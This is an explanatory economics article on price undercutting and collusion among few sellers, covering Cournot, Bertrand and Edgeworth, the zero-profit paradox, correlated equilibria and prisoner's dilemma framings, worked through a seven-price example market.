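# Price undercutting and collusion in repeated oligopoly games

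## The market, the firms and the terms used

An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each one's price affects the others' profits. An oligopoly with two sellers is called a duopoly. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a country road are a duopoly, at least for drivers who will not go further to fill up. A market with ten thousand wheat farmers is not an oligopoly, because one farmer's price does not affect the others' incomes.

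Economists have studied pricing among few sellers since 1838 and still disagree about where prices end up. When firms sell the same product and buyers go to the cheapest, each firm gains by undercutting, which means setting a price just below a rival's to take its customers. In the standard model of a single round of such pricing, even two firms earn no profit. Real firms compete repeatedly, and fear of a rival's response can keep prices up without any agreement. But zero profit is still possible under repeated competition, so theory alone cannot predict what a given group of firms will do.

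### Cost, margin and profit

Marginal cost, written c, is the cost of producing one more unit, and the margin is the price minus marginal cost. A baker who spends 40 cents on flour and energy for one more loaf and sells it for a euro has a margin of 60 cents. The shop's rent is not part of marginal cost, because the baker owes it whether or not the extra loaf is baked. A firm can therefore have a large margin and still lose money if its rent is high enough.

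The monopoly price is the price that brings the largest profit to a seller with no rivals. The textbook *Political economy* illustrates it with a monopolist who sells by the ton and has to lower the price to sell more:

| Output (tons) | Price per ton | Receipts | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | £50 | £4,500 | £4,000 | £500 |
| 100 | £49 | £4,900 | £4,350 | £550 |
| 110 | £48 | £5,280 | £4,700 | £580 |
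| 120 | £46 | £5,520 | £5,000 | £520 |

Raising output from 100 to 110 tons adds £350 to costs, a marginal cost of about £35 a ton, and £380 to receipts, so profit rises by £30. The next ten tons would add £300 to costs but only £240 to receipts, so the monopolist stops at 110 tons and charges £48 a ton.

The costs in this table include enough pay to keep the owner at work, so the last column shows economic profit. Accounting profit does not deduct what the owner's time and money could have earned elsewhere, because the firm is never billed for it. If these forgone earnings made up £400 of the £4,700 in costs, the accounts would show a profit of £980, compared with an economic profit of £580. "Zero profit" in the theory of oligopoly always means zero economic profit. The owner's capital still earns its normal return, so the owner has no reason to close the business, but gains nothing from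 being in this market rather than another.

### A market with seven prices

Maskin and Tirole, in *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* (1988), work with a market small enough to calculate by hand. Two firms sell the same good and have no production costs, so c is zero and the margin is simply the price. At a price p, buyers want a quantity 1 − p: one unit if the good is free, half a unit at a price of one half, nothing at a price of 1. The firms may choose only seven prices, from 0 to 1 in steps of one sixth. Total profit is the price times the quantity, p(1 − p), and it comes out in whole numbers if one counts in thirty-sixths:

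| Price | 0 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity sold | 1 | 5/6 | 4/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Total profit (in units of 1/36) | 0 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 0 |

The cheaper firm serves the whole market and takes the whole profit. If the two prices are equal, the firms split it.

The monopoly price here is 3/6. If both firms charge it, each earns 4.5. If one firm cuts its price to 2/6 while the other stays at 3/6, the firm that cut earns 8 and the other earns nothing. The cut reduces total profit only from 9 to 8 but nearly doubles the profit of the firm that made it. If prices could be set in finer steps, the cut could be smaller and the firm would come closer to doubling its profit.

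### One round and many

Bagwell and Wolinsky (2002) observe in *Game Theory and Industrial Organization* that game theory has become the standard language for analysing such markets. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own alone. Driving on the right is a Nash equilibrium, since nobody gains by being the only one to switch to the left, and so is driving on the left. A game can therefore have several equilibria, and the definition does not guarantee that the players will find a good one. In the seven-price market, two firms charging 3/6 are not in a Nash equilibrium of a single round, because either could earn 8 instead of 4.5 by changing its price alone.

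When the same players play that single round again and again, economists call the round the stage game and the whole sequence a repeated game. If the two petrol stations post their prices every morning, one morning is the stage game. Repetition matters because a strategy can now depend on what has happened. For example, a station could charge 3/6 today and, from tomorrow, charge whatever the other station charged the day before. It could follow this strategy for a year, but the strategy makes no sense in a single round.

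A firm compares a gain today with a loss later by using the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. If money earns 5 per cent a year and the firms set prices once a year, one unit of profit next year is worth about 0.95 today. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that the market disappears in the meantime, δ drops to about 0.86. Firms that reprice every day have a δ very close to 1, since hardly any interest builds up overnight.

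A firm with discount factor δ that expects to earn 4.5 in every round forever values that stream at 4.5 × (1 + δ + δ² + ...), which equals 4.5/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.9, the stream is worth 45. If δ is 0.2, it is worth about 5.6, less than the 8 the firm would earn in a single round by undercutting.

### Cournot, Bertrand and Edgeworth

The theory began with Cournot's *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838), in which he imagined two owners of identical mineral water springs who sell in the same market and have no costs. Each owner chooses the quantity that brings the most income, taking the other's quantity as fixed, and the two quantities together determine a single market price.

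The seven-price market's demand illustrates this if prices can take any value. When the owners sell q₁ and q₂, the price is 1 − q₁ − q₂, and the first owner earns q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂). He earns the most by selling half of what the other leaves unsold, (1 − q₂)/2. If the first owner starts alone and sells 1/2, the second answers with 1/4, the first cuts back to 3/8, the second goes up to 5/16, and the corrections get smaller until both sell 1/3. Neither then wants to change, so Cournot had found what is now called a Nash equilibrium, more than a century before the term existed. The price is 1/3, below the monopoly price of 1/2 but well above the cost of zero.

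Cournot also let the number of sellers grow. For this demand, the equation for n sellers gives a price of 1/(n + 1), which is a quarter with three sellers and one eleventh with ten. Margins shrink as firms enter, but reach zero only in the limit. Many people find this the more believable picture of competition because a fifth seller still lowers the price, as the second did.

The book found few readers. Joseph Bertrand, a well-known French mathematician, reviewed it in 1883, forty-five years after it was published, in an article that mainly objected to the use of algebra in economics. *The "Cournot-Bertrand Debate"* (Magnan de Bornier, 1992) includes a translation of the review and compares it with economists' later interpretations. Only one paragraph of the review deals with duopoly. Bertrand wrote that the two owners would do best to associate, or at least to set a common price. But he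 objected that, whatever the common price, an owwho alone cuts his price will attract all the buyers, and will double his revenue if his rival lets him. He concluded that Cournot's problem has no solution, because "there is no limit to the downward movement".

That paragraph contains neither price equal to marginal cost nor the assumption, now standard in descriptions of Bertrand's model, that each firm treats the other's price as fixed. Magnan de Bornier argues that a mathematician of Bertrand's rank would not have written "no solution" if he had meant "a solution with zero profit", which seems right. He also reads Bertrand as believing that the owners would collude. That is more of an inference, because in the review Bertrand calls a common price their mutual interest and complains that Cournot rejected it, but does not predict what the owners will do.

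The result that carries Bertrand's name came fifteen years later, in Irving Fisher's *Cournot and Mathematical Economics* (1898). Fisher suggested that each seller would more naturally take the rival's price as fixed than the rival's output. Each would then undersell the other "as long as any profit remained", and two sellers would reach the same outcome as unlimited competition. A footnote there cites Bertrand, among others. According to Magnan de Bornier, Edward Chamberlin and Harold Hotelling strengthened the result's association with Bertrand in 1929, and George Stigler stated it in its modern form in 1940. Maskin and Tirole opened their 1988 paper by crediting Bertrand with showing that the equilibrium price equals marginal cost.

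Historians still disagree about who deserves credit for the model of price competition. Morrison (1999), in a reply entitled *Dimand-Dore on cournot-bertrand*, rejects Magnan de Bornier's further claim that Cournot's own sellers compete in prices throughout, and argues that Cournot treated both quantity and price competition. *Give to Caesar What is Caesar's* traces price competition between two firms to Wilhelm Launhardt in 1885. Wible and Hoover (2013) find Bertrand's criticisms already in the manuscripts of the American philosopher Charles Peirce. The dispute does not affect the mathematics, and "Bertrand competition" is now the settled name for a market in which firms set prices at the same time and buyers go to the cheapest.

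The Irish economist Francis Edgeworth sided with Bertrand against Cournot but added a limit on supply. In an 1897 paper, which Magnan de Bornier quotes, Edgeworth supposed that the two springs together could not supply everyone who would want the water at a price of zero. A seller who charges more than the rival then keeps the customers whom the rival cannot serve. Edgeworth concluded that the price would "vibrate irregularly for an indefinite length of time". Later economists used the term Edgeworth cycle for a regular version of this movement, in which small price cuts are followed by a jump back up. Edgeworth's *Review* of Cournot's book (1898) makes the general claim that with few competitors "the solution is indeterminate". Nakano (2026), in *Re-examining Edgeworth's "Field of Competition"*, interprets this as an altogether different idea of competition, as a movement with no resting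 point.

Economists have also long disagreed about how literally to take any of these models. Bagwell and Wolinsky describe a sceptical view that Cournot's and Bertrand's games are parables, which show that firms can end up worse off than they need be even when they know their rivals are as rational as they are. On this view, the finer details don't matter. Other economists think the details do matter, and that Cournot's model fits decisions about how much capacity to build, while Bertrand's fits the pricing that comes afterwards.

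### Collusion, spoken and unspoken

Firms collude when they hold prices above the level that a single round of competition would produce. Collusion is explicit when they coordinate by communication or agreement, as in a cartel. For example, the owners of the two petrol stations might telephone each other and agree on a price. Spector (2023), in *A paradoxical convergence*, notes that cartels were widespread in Bertrand's day, both in France after the 1870s and in other industrial countries.

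Collusion is tacit when firms keep prices high without communicating because each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut. Each station owner, for example, knows that the other can read the sign across the road and will respond to a morning cut with one that afternoon. Fisher described this behavior in 1898. He wrote that no businessman assumes a rival will stand still, any more than a chess player does, and that a seller may take great care not to "break the market and provoke a rate war".

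Sixty years earlier, Cournot had asked why the two spring owners do not stay at the monopoly price, where both would earn more. In the units of the seven-price market, each earns 4.5 when they share the monopoly output equally. If one owner raises output to the most profitable level given the rival's current output, that owner's profit rises to about 5.1 and the rival's falls to about 3.4. The rival then adjusts, and the first owner's profit drops to about 4.2, less than at the start. Further adjustments bring both profits to 4. Cournot called the first move a mistake for which the owner "will soon be punished", and thought only a "formal engagement" could prevent it, because people lack foresight.

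But an owner who foresees the punishment has a reason not to make the first move, so no contract seems necessary. Price competition makes the temptation much larger, 8 against 4.5, but also makes the possible punishment harsher, since a rival can cut the price until there is no profit left. This leaves open why firms that all understand this, and would all gain from high prices, so often fail to maintain them.

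## Undercutting in a single round

In the standard model of a single round of price competition, two firms sell identical goods. They have the same constant marginal cost, so the thousandth unit costs as much to make as the first. Neither has a capacity limit, so the cheaper firm can serve the whole market. Buyers know both prices and choose the lower one. The firms set their prices once, at the same time. In the basic version, prices can take any value, so a firm can undercut its rival by even a thousandth of a cent.

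Under these premises, two firms price at cost and earn no profit. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox, because a market with two sellers ends up with the same price as a market with thousands. Margins can be positive in a single round if the goods differ or the firms have limited capacity, but the basic model leaves out both.

### Why both firms price at cost

It is a Nash equilibrium for both firms to price at cost, because neither would gain by changing its own price. Each firm earns zero profit. A firm that raised its price would lose all its customers and still earn zero, and one that lowered its price would sell at a loss.

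With any other pair of prices, at least one firm would gain from a change. The table shows why, for a demand of 1 − p, no costs, and prices that can take any value:

| Pair of prices | Example | Profitable change |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, above cost | Both charge 0.40 and earn 0.12 each | Either firm cuts to 0.39 and earns about 0.24 |
| Different, both above cost | One charges 0.30 and the other 0.40, and the dearer firm earns nothing | The dearer firm matches 0.30 and earns 0.105 |
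| One at cost, one above | One charges 0 and the other 0.40, and neither earns anything | The cheaper firm raises its price to 0.39 and earns about 0.24 |

Prices below cost are not an equilibrium either, because any firm that makes sales loses money and would do better to raise its price to cost.

Amir and Evstigneev (2017), in *A new look at the classical Bertrand duopoly*, prove the result by going through these cases and identify exactly what it requires of demand. For every price above cost, there must be a lower price, still above cost, at which a firm serving the whole market would earn more than it would by splitting the market equally at the higher price. Each firm then has a reason to undercut any shared price above cost. If the condition fails at some price, both firms charging that price is a second equilibrium.

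The condition is easy to meet. As long as buyers don't buy more when the price goes up, a firm can undercut to any price more than halfway from cost to the original price, because it keeps more than half the margin and sells at least as much as the whole market did at the original price. Even a large cut can be more profitable than sharing. Against a rival at 0.40, a firm that charges 0.21 earns about 0.17, compared with 0.12 from sharing.

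Each firm in this model sets its price only once, so there is no price war in which one cut follows another. The cuts in the table are changes that a firm would want to make if it knew the other's price. When both firms price at cost, neither would want to change its price, and this is true of no other pair of prices. The proof does not show how each firm would come to predict the other's price correctly.

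The equilibrium price also equals cost with three or more firms. Suppose the lowest price is above cost. The firms cannot all earn more than half of the total profit at that price, so at least one would gain by undercutting. If only one firm prices at cost, it would gain by raising its price a little. So at least two firms price at cost in equilibrium. Hoernig (2005), in *Bertrand Equilibria and Sharing Rules*, notes that the remaining firms can charge any price at or above cost, or pick their prices at random, without affecting output, profits or what buyers pay. Unlike in Cournot's model, the price falls from 1/2 to zero when a second firm enters, and further entry does not change it.

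### Unequal costs

Suppose the first firm still has no costs, but the second has a marginal cost of 0.30. The second firm loses money if it sells below 0.30, so the first can take the whole market at about that price. It earns 0.30 × 0.70, or 0.21, which is 84 per cent of the monopoly profit of 0.25. Zero profit therefore depends on equal costs, and a firm with a large cost advantage can earn nearly as much as a monopolist. If the second firm's cost were above the monopoly price of 0.50, the first would charge the monopoly price. With more than two firms, the second-lowest cost limits what the lowest-cost firm can charge.

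If both firms charge 0.30 and split the market, the first firm earns only 0.105. It would earn more at 0.299 and still more at 0.2999, so it has no best price. Textbooks often avoid this problem by assuming that buyers prefer the low-cost firm when prices are equal, or that prices move in small steps. *Bertrand without fudge* (Blume, 2003) shows that neither assumption is necessary. In Blume's equilibrium, the first firm charges exactly 0.30 and the second picks a price at random from a narrow band above 0.30.

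If that band runs from 0.30 to 0.40, the second firm always charges more, and the first earns 0.21. If the first firm raised its price to 0.31, it would earn about 0.214 when it made the sale, but the second firm would charge less one time in ten, so the first firm's average profit would fall to about 0.19. The second firm earns nothing and cannot do better, because it would have to sell below its own cost to win customers.

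### Random prices and private recommendations

When firms have equal costs, a firm can't escape undercutting by choosing its price at random, even though its rival then doesn't know what price to undercut.

Suppose both firms draw prices from the range 0.20 to 0.40. A firm that charges 0.20 always makes the sale and earns 0.16. A firm will choose at random among several prices only if they all earn the same on average, since otherwise it would stick to the best one. A firm that charges 0.40 earns 0.24 when it wins the sale, so it would have to win two times in three to do as well as at 0.20. But the rival never charges more than 0.40, so a firm at that price can at best tie. If the rival often charged exactly 0.40, so that ties were common, the firm would do better to charge 0.399.

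Changing the odds or the range of prices does not help, because whenever the range lies above cost, its lowest price earns a definite profit and prices near its top earn almost nothing. Kaplan and Wettstein (2000) prove this in *The possibility of mixed-strategy equilibria* by showing that in any equilibrium above cost, both firms would have to draw from the same range, and neither could choose any single price with positive probability.

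The firms could instead coordinate through a mediator, who draws a pair of prices at random, with odds known to both firms, and privately recommends one price to each. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if each firm does best by following its recommendation when the other does too. Traffic lights work similarly, since each driver sees only one light and does best to obey it if the drivers on the other road obey theirs. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which one firm's recommendation carries no information about the other's. In many games, players can do better with a mediator than in any Nash equilibrium, which raises the question of whether a mediator could help two firms.

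If the mediator always recommends 0.40 to one firm and 0.39 to the other, the firm that hears 0.40 knows its rival will charge 0.39 and cuts its own price to 0.38. Drawing the recommendations from a wide range can stop a firm from working out its rival's price, but it still cannot keep prices above cost. Jann and Schottmüller (2014), in *Correlated equilibria in homogenous good Bertrand competition*, prove that pricing at cost is the only correlated equilibrium, provided that demand does not rise with the price and that monopoly profit has a maximum.

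The argument is to assume that some scheme keeps prices above cost and look for a firm that would gain by disobeying the mediator. Since the firms are identical, one can average the scheme with a copy in which they swap roles. The averaged scheme treats both firms alike and leaves total profit unchanged. Let T be the highest price that buyers might end up paying. T cannot be above the monopoly price, because a firm with a higher recommendation would do better to charge the monopoly price. The mediator also cannot recommend equal prices above cost with positive probability, because a firm could then charge slightly less and win the whole market instead of half. The mediator never recommends a price above T, because a firm would sell nothing at that price and could earn something by charging less.

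Now suppose T is 0.40 and one firm charges 0.30 whenever its recommendation is between 0.30 and 0.40, the top quarter of the range from zero to T. It follows all other recommendations. When the firm cuts its price this way and the rival's price is below 0.30, the firm sells nothing, just as it would have without the cut. The rule therefore makes a difference only when the rival's recommendation is also in the top quarter (or exactly 0.30, in which case the firm gains).

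When both recommendations are in the top quarter, the firm has a 50% chance of having the lower one. If it obeys, it earns at most 0.24 when its recommendation is lower and nothing otherwise, so at most 0.12 on average. If it charges 0.30 instead, it wins every time and earns 0.21. The firm earns more by disobeying, so the scheme is not an equilibrium.

The argument does not depend on T being 0.40. By following the rule, the firm gives up at most a quarter of T per unit on sales it would have made anyway, and earns three quarters of T per unit equally often, when it would otherwise have sold nothing. Only a scheme in which T equals cost survives. Jann and Schottmüller extend the proof to any number of firms with unequal costs, and find that buyers never pay more than the second-lowest cost.

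### Profit without a ceiling

Both arguments rely on there being a highest price, which may not exist if monopoly profit grows without limit as the price rises. *A folk theorem for one-shot Bertrand games* (Baye and Morgan, 1999) shows that the firms can then earn any finite profit in equilibrium, even in a single round.

In the simplest case, two firms with no costs face one buyer who wants one unit and will pay any price for it. Each firm picks its price at random, never below k, so that the chance that its price is above p is k/p, where k can be any positive number. If k is 10, each firm charges more than 20 half the time, more than 100 one time in ten, and more than 1,000 one time in a hundred.

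If its rival does this, a firm that charges p makes the sale with probability k/p. Its expected profit is p × k/p = k at any price of k or more. A price below k would always win the sale but earn less than k. Neither firm can gain by changing its strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium in which each earns k, however large k is.

A firm that charges a higher price wins the market less often, but here the larger profit when it wins exactly makes up for this. For this to hold at ever higher prices, the profit from winning has to grow without limit. Kaplan and Wettstein prove that equilibria other than pricing at cost exist if and only if price times quantity sold grows without limit as the price rises. Demand curves meet this condition if sales always fall by the same percentage, less than 1 per cent, for every 1 per cent rise in price. Economists often use such curves because they are easy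 to work with, so they can build a model that has these other equilibria by accident.

This outcome can't occur in a real market because buyers have limited money. As Kaplan and Wettstein write, "In any conceivable market, the revenue function is bounded." Suppose the buyer has only 100 to spend and k is 10. The buyer can't pay prices above 100, so each firm might move the one-in-ten chance it gave them to exactly 100. But a firm that charges 100 would then win only half the time when its rival also charges 100, and never otherwise, so it would earn 5 on average. Just below 100 it would earn almost 10. Both firms therefore abandon 100, and the same problem recurs at each new highest price until the price reaches cost.

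The incentive to abandon the original plan is weak, though. A firm that sticks to it earns 9.5 on average, and no other strategy would earn it more than 10. Two firms that overlooked a possible gain of about 5 per cent could each keep nearly a tenth of the monopoly profit. The zero-profit result depends on firms pursuing even small gains.

### Prices in whole cents

Shops charge whole cents, so a firm cannot undercut by less than one cent. *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for studying price competition on a grid, where only certain prices are possible.

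The market with seven prices has a very coarse price grid. When two firms share the market at 3/6, either gains by cutting to 2/6, as before. At 2/6 they earn 4 each, in units of 1/36, and either could earn 5 by cutting to 1/6. At 1/6 they earn 2.5 each. The only lower price is zero, which would earn nothing, and a firm that raised its price would lose all its customers. Both firms charging 1/6 is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both charging zero.

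With steps of one sixth, the two firms together earn 5, more than half of the monopoly profit of 9. With steps of one hundredth, two firms pricing one step above cost would together earn only about 4 per cent of the monopoly profit. A one-cent margin matters little to two car dealers, but two shops selling a sweet that costs them five cents could keep a margin of 20 per cent of cost.

How many steps above cost the price can be depends on whether a firm earns more by sharing the market or by undercutting by one step. Suppose buyers want the same quantity at every relevant price, and let P be the profit from serving the whole market at one step above cost. If n firms all charge m steps above cost, each earns mP/n, while a firm that undercuts earns (m − 1)P. With two firms, sharing is at least as profitable as undercutting if m is 1 or 2, but with three or more firms, this is true only if m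 is 1. When a lower price also attracts extra buyers, two firms can no longer stay two steps above cost, as the seven-price market shows.

Private recommendations do not help on a grid either. Maiti and colleagues prove that in any correlated equilibrium between two firms with equal costs, neither can expect to earn more than it would by serving the whole market at one step above cost. The limit is tighter for the demand in the seven-price market. *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games* (2025) proves that only Nash equilibria can occur there, even in a wider class of outcomes that includes some produced by learning software. The mediator can then only choose between both firms pricing at cost and both pricing one step above it.

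### The case for trying a higher price

A firm that prices at cost earns zero no matter what its rival charges. Any higher price at which someone would buy also earns zero if the rival is cheaper, but it earns a profit if the rival charges more. Every such price therefore weakly dominates pricing at cost, meaning that it never does worse and sometimes does better.

Jann and Schottmüller point out a related weakness. If a firm expects its rival to price at cost, it earns nothing at any price from cost upwards. Each of these prices is therefore a best response to a rational choice by the rival. Two firms that are rational, and know that the other is rational, could still charge almost any price. For both to price at cost, each must also predict the other's price correctly.

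A higher price is still not an equilibrium. If one firm charges 0.10, its rival does best by charging just below 0.10, and the first firm earns nothing. The first firm has no reason to price exactly at cost, but it can't expect a profit at any other price either.

The objection also depends on continuous prices and exactly equal costs, which real markets lack. On the seven-price grid, a firm that expects its rival to charge 1/6 earns less by charging anything else, so that equilibrium has no such weakness. Kartik (2010), in *A Note on Undominated Bertrand Equilibria*, proves that when two firms' costs differ, the low-cost firm serves the whole market at a price equal to the other firm's cost in every equilibrium without weakly dominated strategies. If the costs are 0 and 0.01, the price is 0.01. The low-cost firm's margin equals the cost difference, so it shrinks to zero as the costs become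 equal.

*Revisiting Bertrand Competition with Captive Customers*, a summary of a 2025 paper by David Myatt and David Ronayne, describes another way to remove dominated prices when costs differ. Myatt and Ronayne give each firm a few captive customers, who never consider buying elsewhere, and then let the number of captive customers shrink towards zero. The most efficient firm still serves everyone at a price equal to the second-lowest cost. But its rivals all charge more than their own costs, and each sometimes charges its monopoly price. Most posted prices are therefore higher than the competitive price buyers pay, and a survey of posted prices would overstate what buyers pay in such a market.

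*Robustness to strategic uncertainty in price competition* (Andersson, Argenton and Weibull, 2010) tests the objection for firms with equal costs. In its model, each firm is slightly unsure of its rival's price and treats it as a random draw from, for example, a bell curve centred on the actual price, with a standard deviation of t. A small price increase then makes a firm only somewhat more likely to lose all its customers, rather than certain to lose them, so both firms charge a little more than cost.

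Π(p) is the profit from serving the whole market at price p, and Π′(p) is the rate at which that profit rises with the price. With a bell curve, the firms are in equilibrium when t × Π′(p)/Π(p) is about 0.8. As t falls, Π′(p)/Π(p) must rise, which happens only where Π(p) is close to zero. The price therefore approaches cost as the uncertainty disappears, and Andersson and colleagues conclude that the zero-profit equilibrium is robust even though its strategies are weakly dominated.

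The less uncertainty remains, the closer the price gets to cost. With demand of 1 − p and no costs, a standard deviation of 0.01 gives a price of about 0.012, and the firms together earn less than 5 per cent of the monopoly profit. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the price is about 0.11 and they earn 39 per cent of the monopoly profit. Firms that are fairly unsure of each other's prices can therefore keep a substantial margin in a single round without collusion.

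## How far the prisoner's dilemma describes price competition

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if neither had. In the story behind the name, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess, although both would be better off if both stayed silent.

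The prisoner's dilemma is an exact description of undercutting when firms can choose between only two prices, and a less accurate one when they have more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the prison story to explain the game to psychologists.

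### Two prices at a time

Game theorists call staying silent "cooperating" and confessing "defecting", and they give each payoff a letter. T, the temptation, is what a player gets for defecting while the other cooperates. R, the reward, is what each player gets if both cooperate, and P, the punishment, is what each gets if both defect. S, the sucker's payoff, is what a player gets for cooperating while the other defects. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S.

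Suppose the two firms in the seven-price market can charge only 3/6 or 2/6. One firm's profit, in units of 1/36, is then:

| | Rival charges 3/6 | Rival charges 2/6 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges 3/6 | R = 4.5 | S = 0 |
| Firm charges 2/6 | T = 8 | P = 4 |

Charging 2/6 strictly dominates charging 3/6, meaning it earns more whatever the rival does. Both firms therefore charge 2/6, and each earns 4 instead of 4.5. A firm needs to know only its own payoffs to see that it should cut its price, not its rival's payoffs or even whether its rival is rational.

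The same thing happens one step lower, and the table shows where it begins and ends:

| Choice of prices | T | R | P | S | Prisoner's dilemma? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/6 or 3/6 | 9 | 4 | 4.5 | 0 | No, both firms gain if both cut |
| 3/6 or 2/6 | 8 | 4.5 | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| 2/6 or 1/6 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 0 | Yes |
| 1/6 or 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | No, a firm that cuts earns nothing |

If prices came in whole cents and the monopoly price were 50 cents, there would be 49 dilemmas in a row, from 50 cents down to 1 cent. A third firm makes undercutting more tempting, because three firms that share the market at 3/6 earn 3 each, while one that cuts alone still earns 8.

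The gain from undercutting alone is also large compared with what the firms lose when they all undercut. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) compare dilemmas by dividing the gain from defecting alone, T − R, by the benefit of cooperating together, R − P. This ratio is 7 for the choice between 3/6 and 2/6, and about 0.7 for the choice between 2/6 and 1/6. It is never above 2.57 in the laboratory experiments they pool. For a cut from 50 cents to 49, it is about 2,500, because a firm that cuts alone nearly doubles its profit, while each firm loses almost nothing if both cut. Firms could make many such cuts before the total loss became noticeable.

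"Cooperation" here refers only to the firms' interests. When both firms cut their prices from 3/6 to 2/6, they lose a combined 1. Buyers gain 3.5 in the same units, if one measures their benefit as the most they would have paid minus what they pay.

### More than two prices

With all seven prices available, the best reply depends on what the rival charges:

| Rival's price | 0 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 or more |
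|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply | Any price | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 |
| Profit from best reply | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 9 |

*A Critique of Continuous Models in Game Theory* (Hasker, 2026) derives the same pattern for any small price step. A firm ignores a rival that charges more than the monopoly price, undercuts by one step if the rival's price is at least two steps above cost, and matches the rival's price if it is one step above cost.

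No price is now the best choice against every rival price. If the rival charges 3/6, a firm earns 5 by charging 1/6 but 8 by charging 2/6. No price strictly dominates any other, because all seven earn nothing against a rival who charges zero.

The Stanford Encyclopedia calls a game a "dominance PD" if defecting is the dominant choice, and an "equilibrium PD" if mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The two definitions are equivalent when each player has two actions. When firms can choose among the prices 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, price competition is only an equilibrium PD, since 1/6 does not dominate 2/6. If they can also choose zero, there are two equilibria, so the game no longer meets even the weaker definition.

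Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, place price competition in a wider class of "social dilemmas", in which the only equilibrium leaves every player worse off than the outcome with the highest total payoff. To simplify their calculations, they assume that each player expects the others either to cooperate fully or to defect fully. They note that this is trivially true in the prisoner's dilemma but is a strong assumption about firms with many prices to choose from.

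Having many prices also makes it harder to cooperate. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) contrasts the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one way to cooperate, with pricing, where firms that cannot communicate have to settle on one of many prices above the competitive level. In the seven-price market, both firms earn more at a shared price of 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6 than at 1/6. If one firm aims for 3/6 and the other for 2/6, the first earns nothing and may well conclude that its rival is undercutting it, although both were trying to keep prices up.

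### Which prices a firm can justify

A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about what the other player will do, where the other player's expected behaviour can be justified in the same way, and so on without end. Only defecting is rationalizable in the two-action dilemma, but every price is rationalizable when firms sell identical goods and can choose any price from zero upwards.

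A firm that expects its rival to charge zero can justify even a price of 0.45, since no price would earn it a profit. It can explain why the rival would charge zero by supposing that the rival expects the same from it. Jann and Schottmüller contrast this with price competition between firms that sell differentiated goods, where only the equilibrium price is rationalizable in a standard model.

The result depends on whether firms may charge exactly zero. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a chapter of lecture notes on game theory, uses the same demand but sets a minimum price of one cent. Prices above 50 cents are eliminated first because they are strictly dominated. A firm that charges 50 cents then sells only if its rival also charges 50 cents. It would do better to charge 49 cents nine times in ten and 1 cent the rest of the time. Against a rival at 50 cents, this mix earns about 0.23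 on average, compared with 0.125 from sharing the market. It also earns something against every lower price, where 50 cents earns nothing. Once 50 cents is eliminated, the same argument rules out 49 cents, then 48, and so on until only 1 cent is left.

If firms can charge any price above zero but not zero itself, which prices are rationalizable depends on the definition used. Apt, in *The Many Faces of Rationalizability*, shows that there is then no best reply to a rival at or below the monopoly price, because a firm can always undercut by a little less. Only the monopoly price is ever a best reply, so the first round eliminates all other prices. Under one standard definition, the monopoly price then survives because a firm compares it only with the prices that remain. Under another, a firm may still compare it with eliminated prices, so it is eliminated too and no price is left. Apt considers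 the first conclusion too weak for this market. Because such details can change the result from the monopoly price to no price or every price, the theory is not much of a guide to what firms will do.

Other models of competition give firmer answers. In Cournot's market with two springs, no owner would sell more than 1/2. Given that, neither would sell less than 1/4, so neither would sell more than 3/8, and repeating the argument narrows the range to the equilibrium quantity of 1/3. But with three owners, the argument stops after the first step. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, study two sellers in a market where the cheaper one gets a larger share of the buyers instead of all of them. When prices lie on a grid with steps no larger than ε, repeatedly removing strictly dominated prices leaves only prices within 2ε of the one-round equilibrium,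 and they prove that a broad class of learning software ends up there too. A firm in their market always keeps some customers, so no rival price can leave it with zero profit at every price it could charge.

*Iterated Elimination of Dominated Strategies in a Bertrand-Edgeworth Model* (Börgers, 1992) considers firms with limited capacity. Repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies leaves only prices close to the competitive price if, after any one firm dropped out, the others could still meet all demand at a price equal to cost.

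### Removing prices round by round

In the seven-price market with zero included, strict dominance removes nothing. Weak dominance, which allows ties, does. In each round, both firms drop every weakly dominated price and then compare the ones that remain:

| Round | Prices removed | Reason | Prices left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 4/6, 5/6 and 1 | 1/6 weakly dominates 0, and 3/6 weakly dominates the prices above it | 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 |
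| 2 | 3/6 | Against 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, it earns 0, 0 and 4.5, while 2/6 earns 0, 4 and 8 | 1/6, 2/6 |
| 3 | 2/6 | Against 1/6 and 2/6, it earns 0 and 4, while 1/6 earns 2.5 and 5 | 1/6 |

Eliminating the price of zero is the most important step. After that, a firm that charges 1/6 always earns something, and 1/6 strictly dominates the highest remaining price at every stage of elimination. The argument for abandoning high prices therefore depends on each firm's confidence that its rival will not charge zero.

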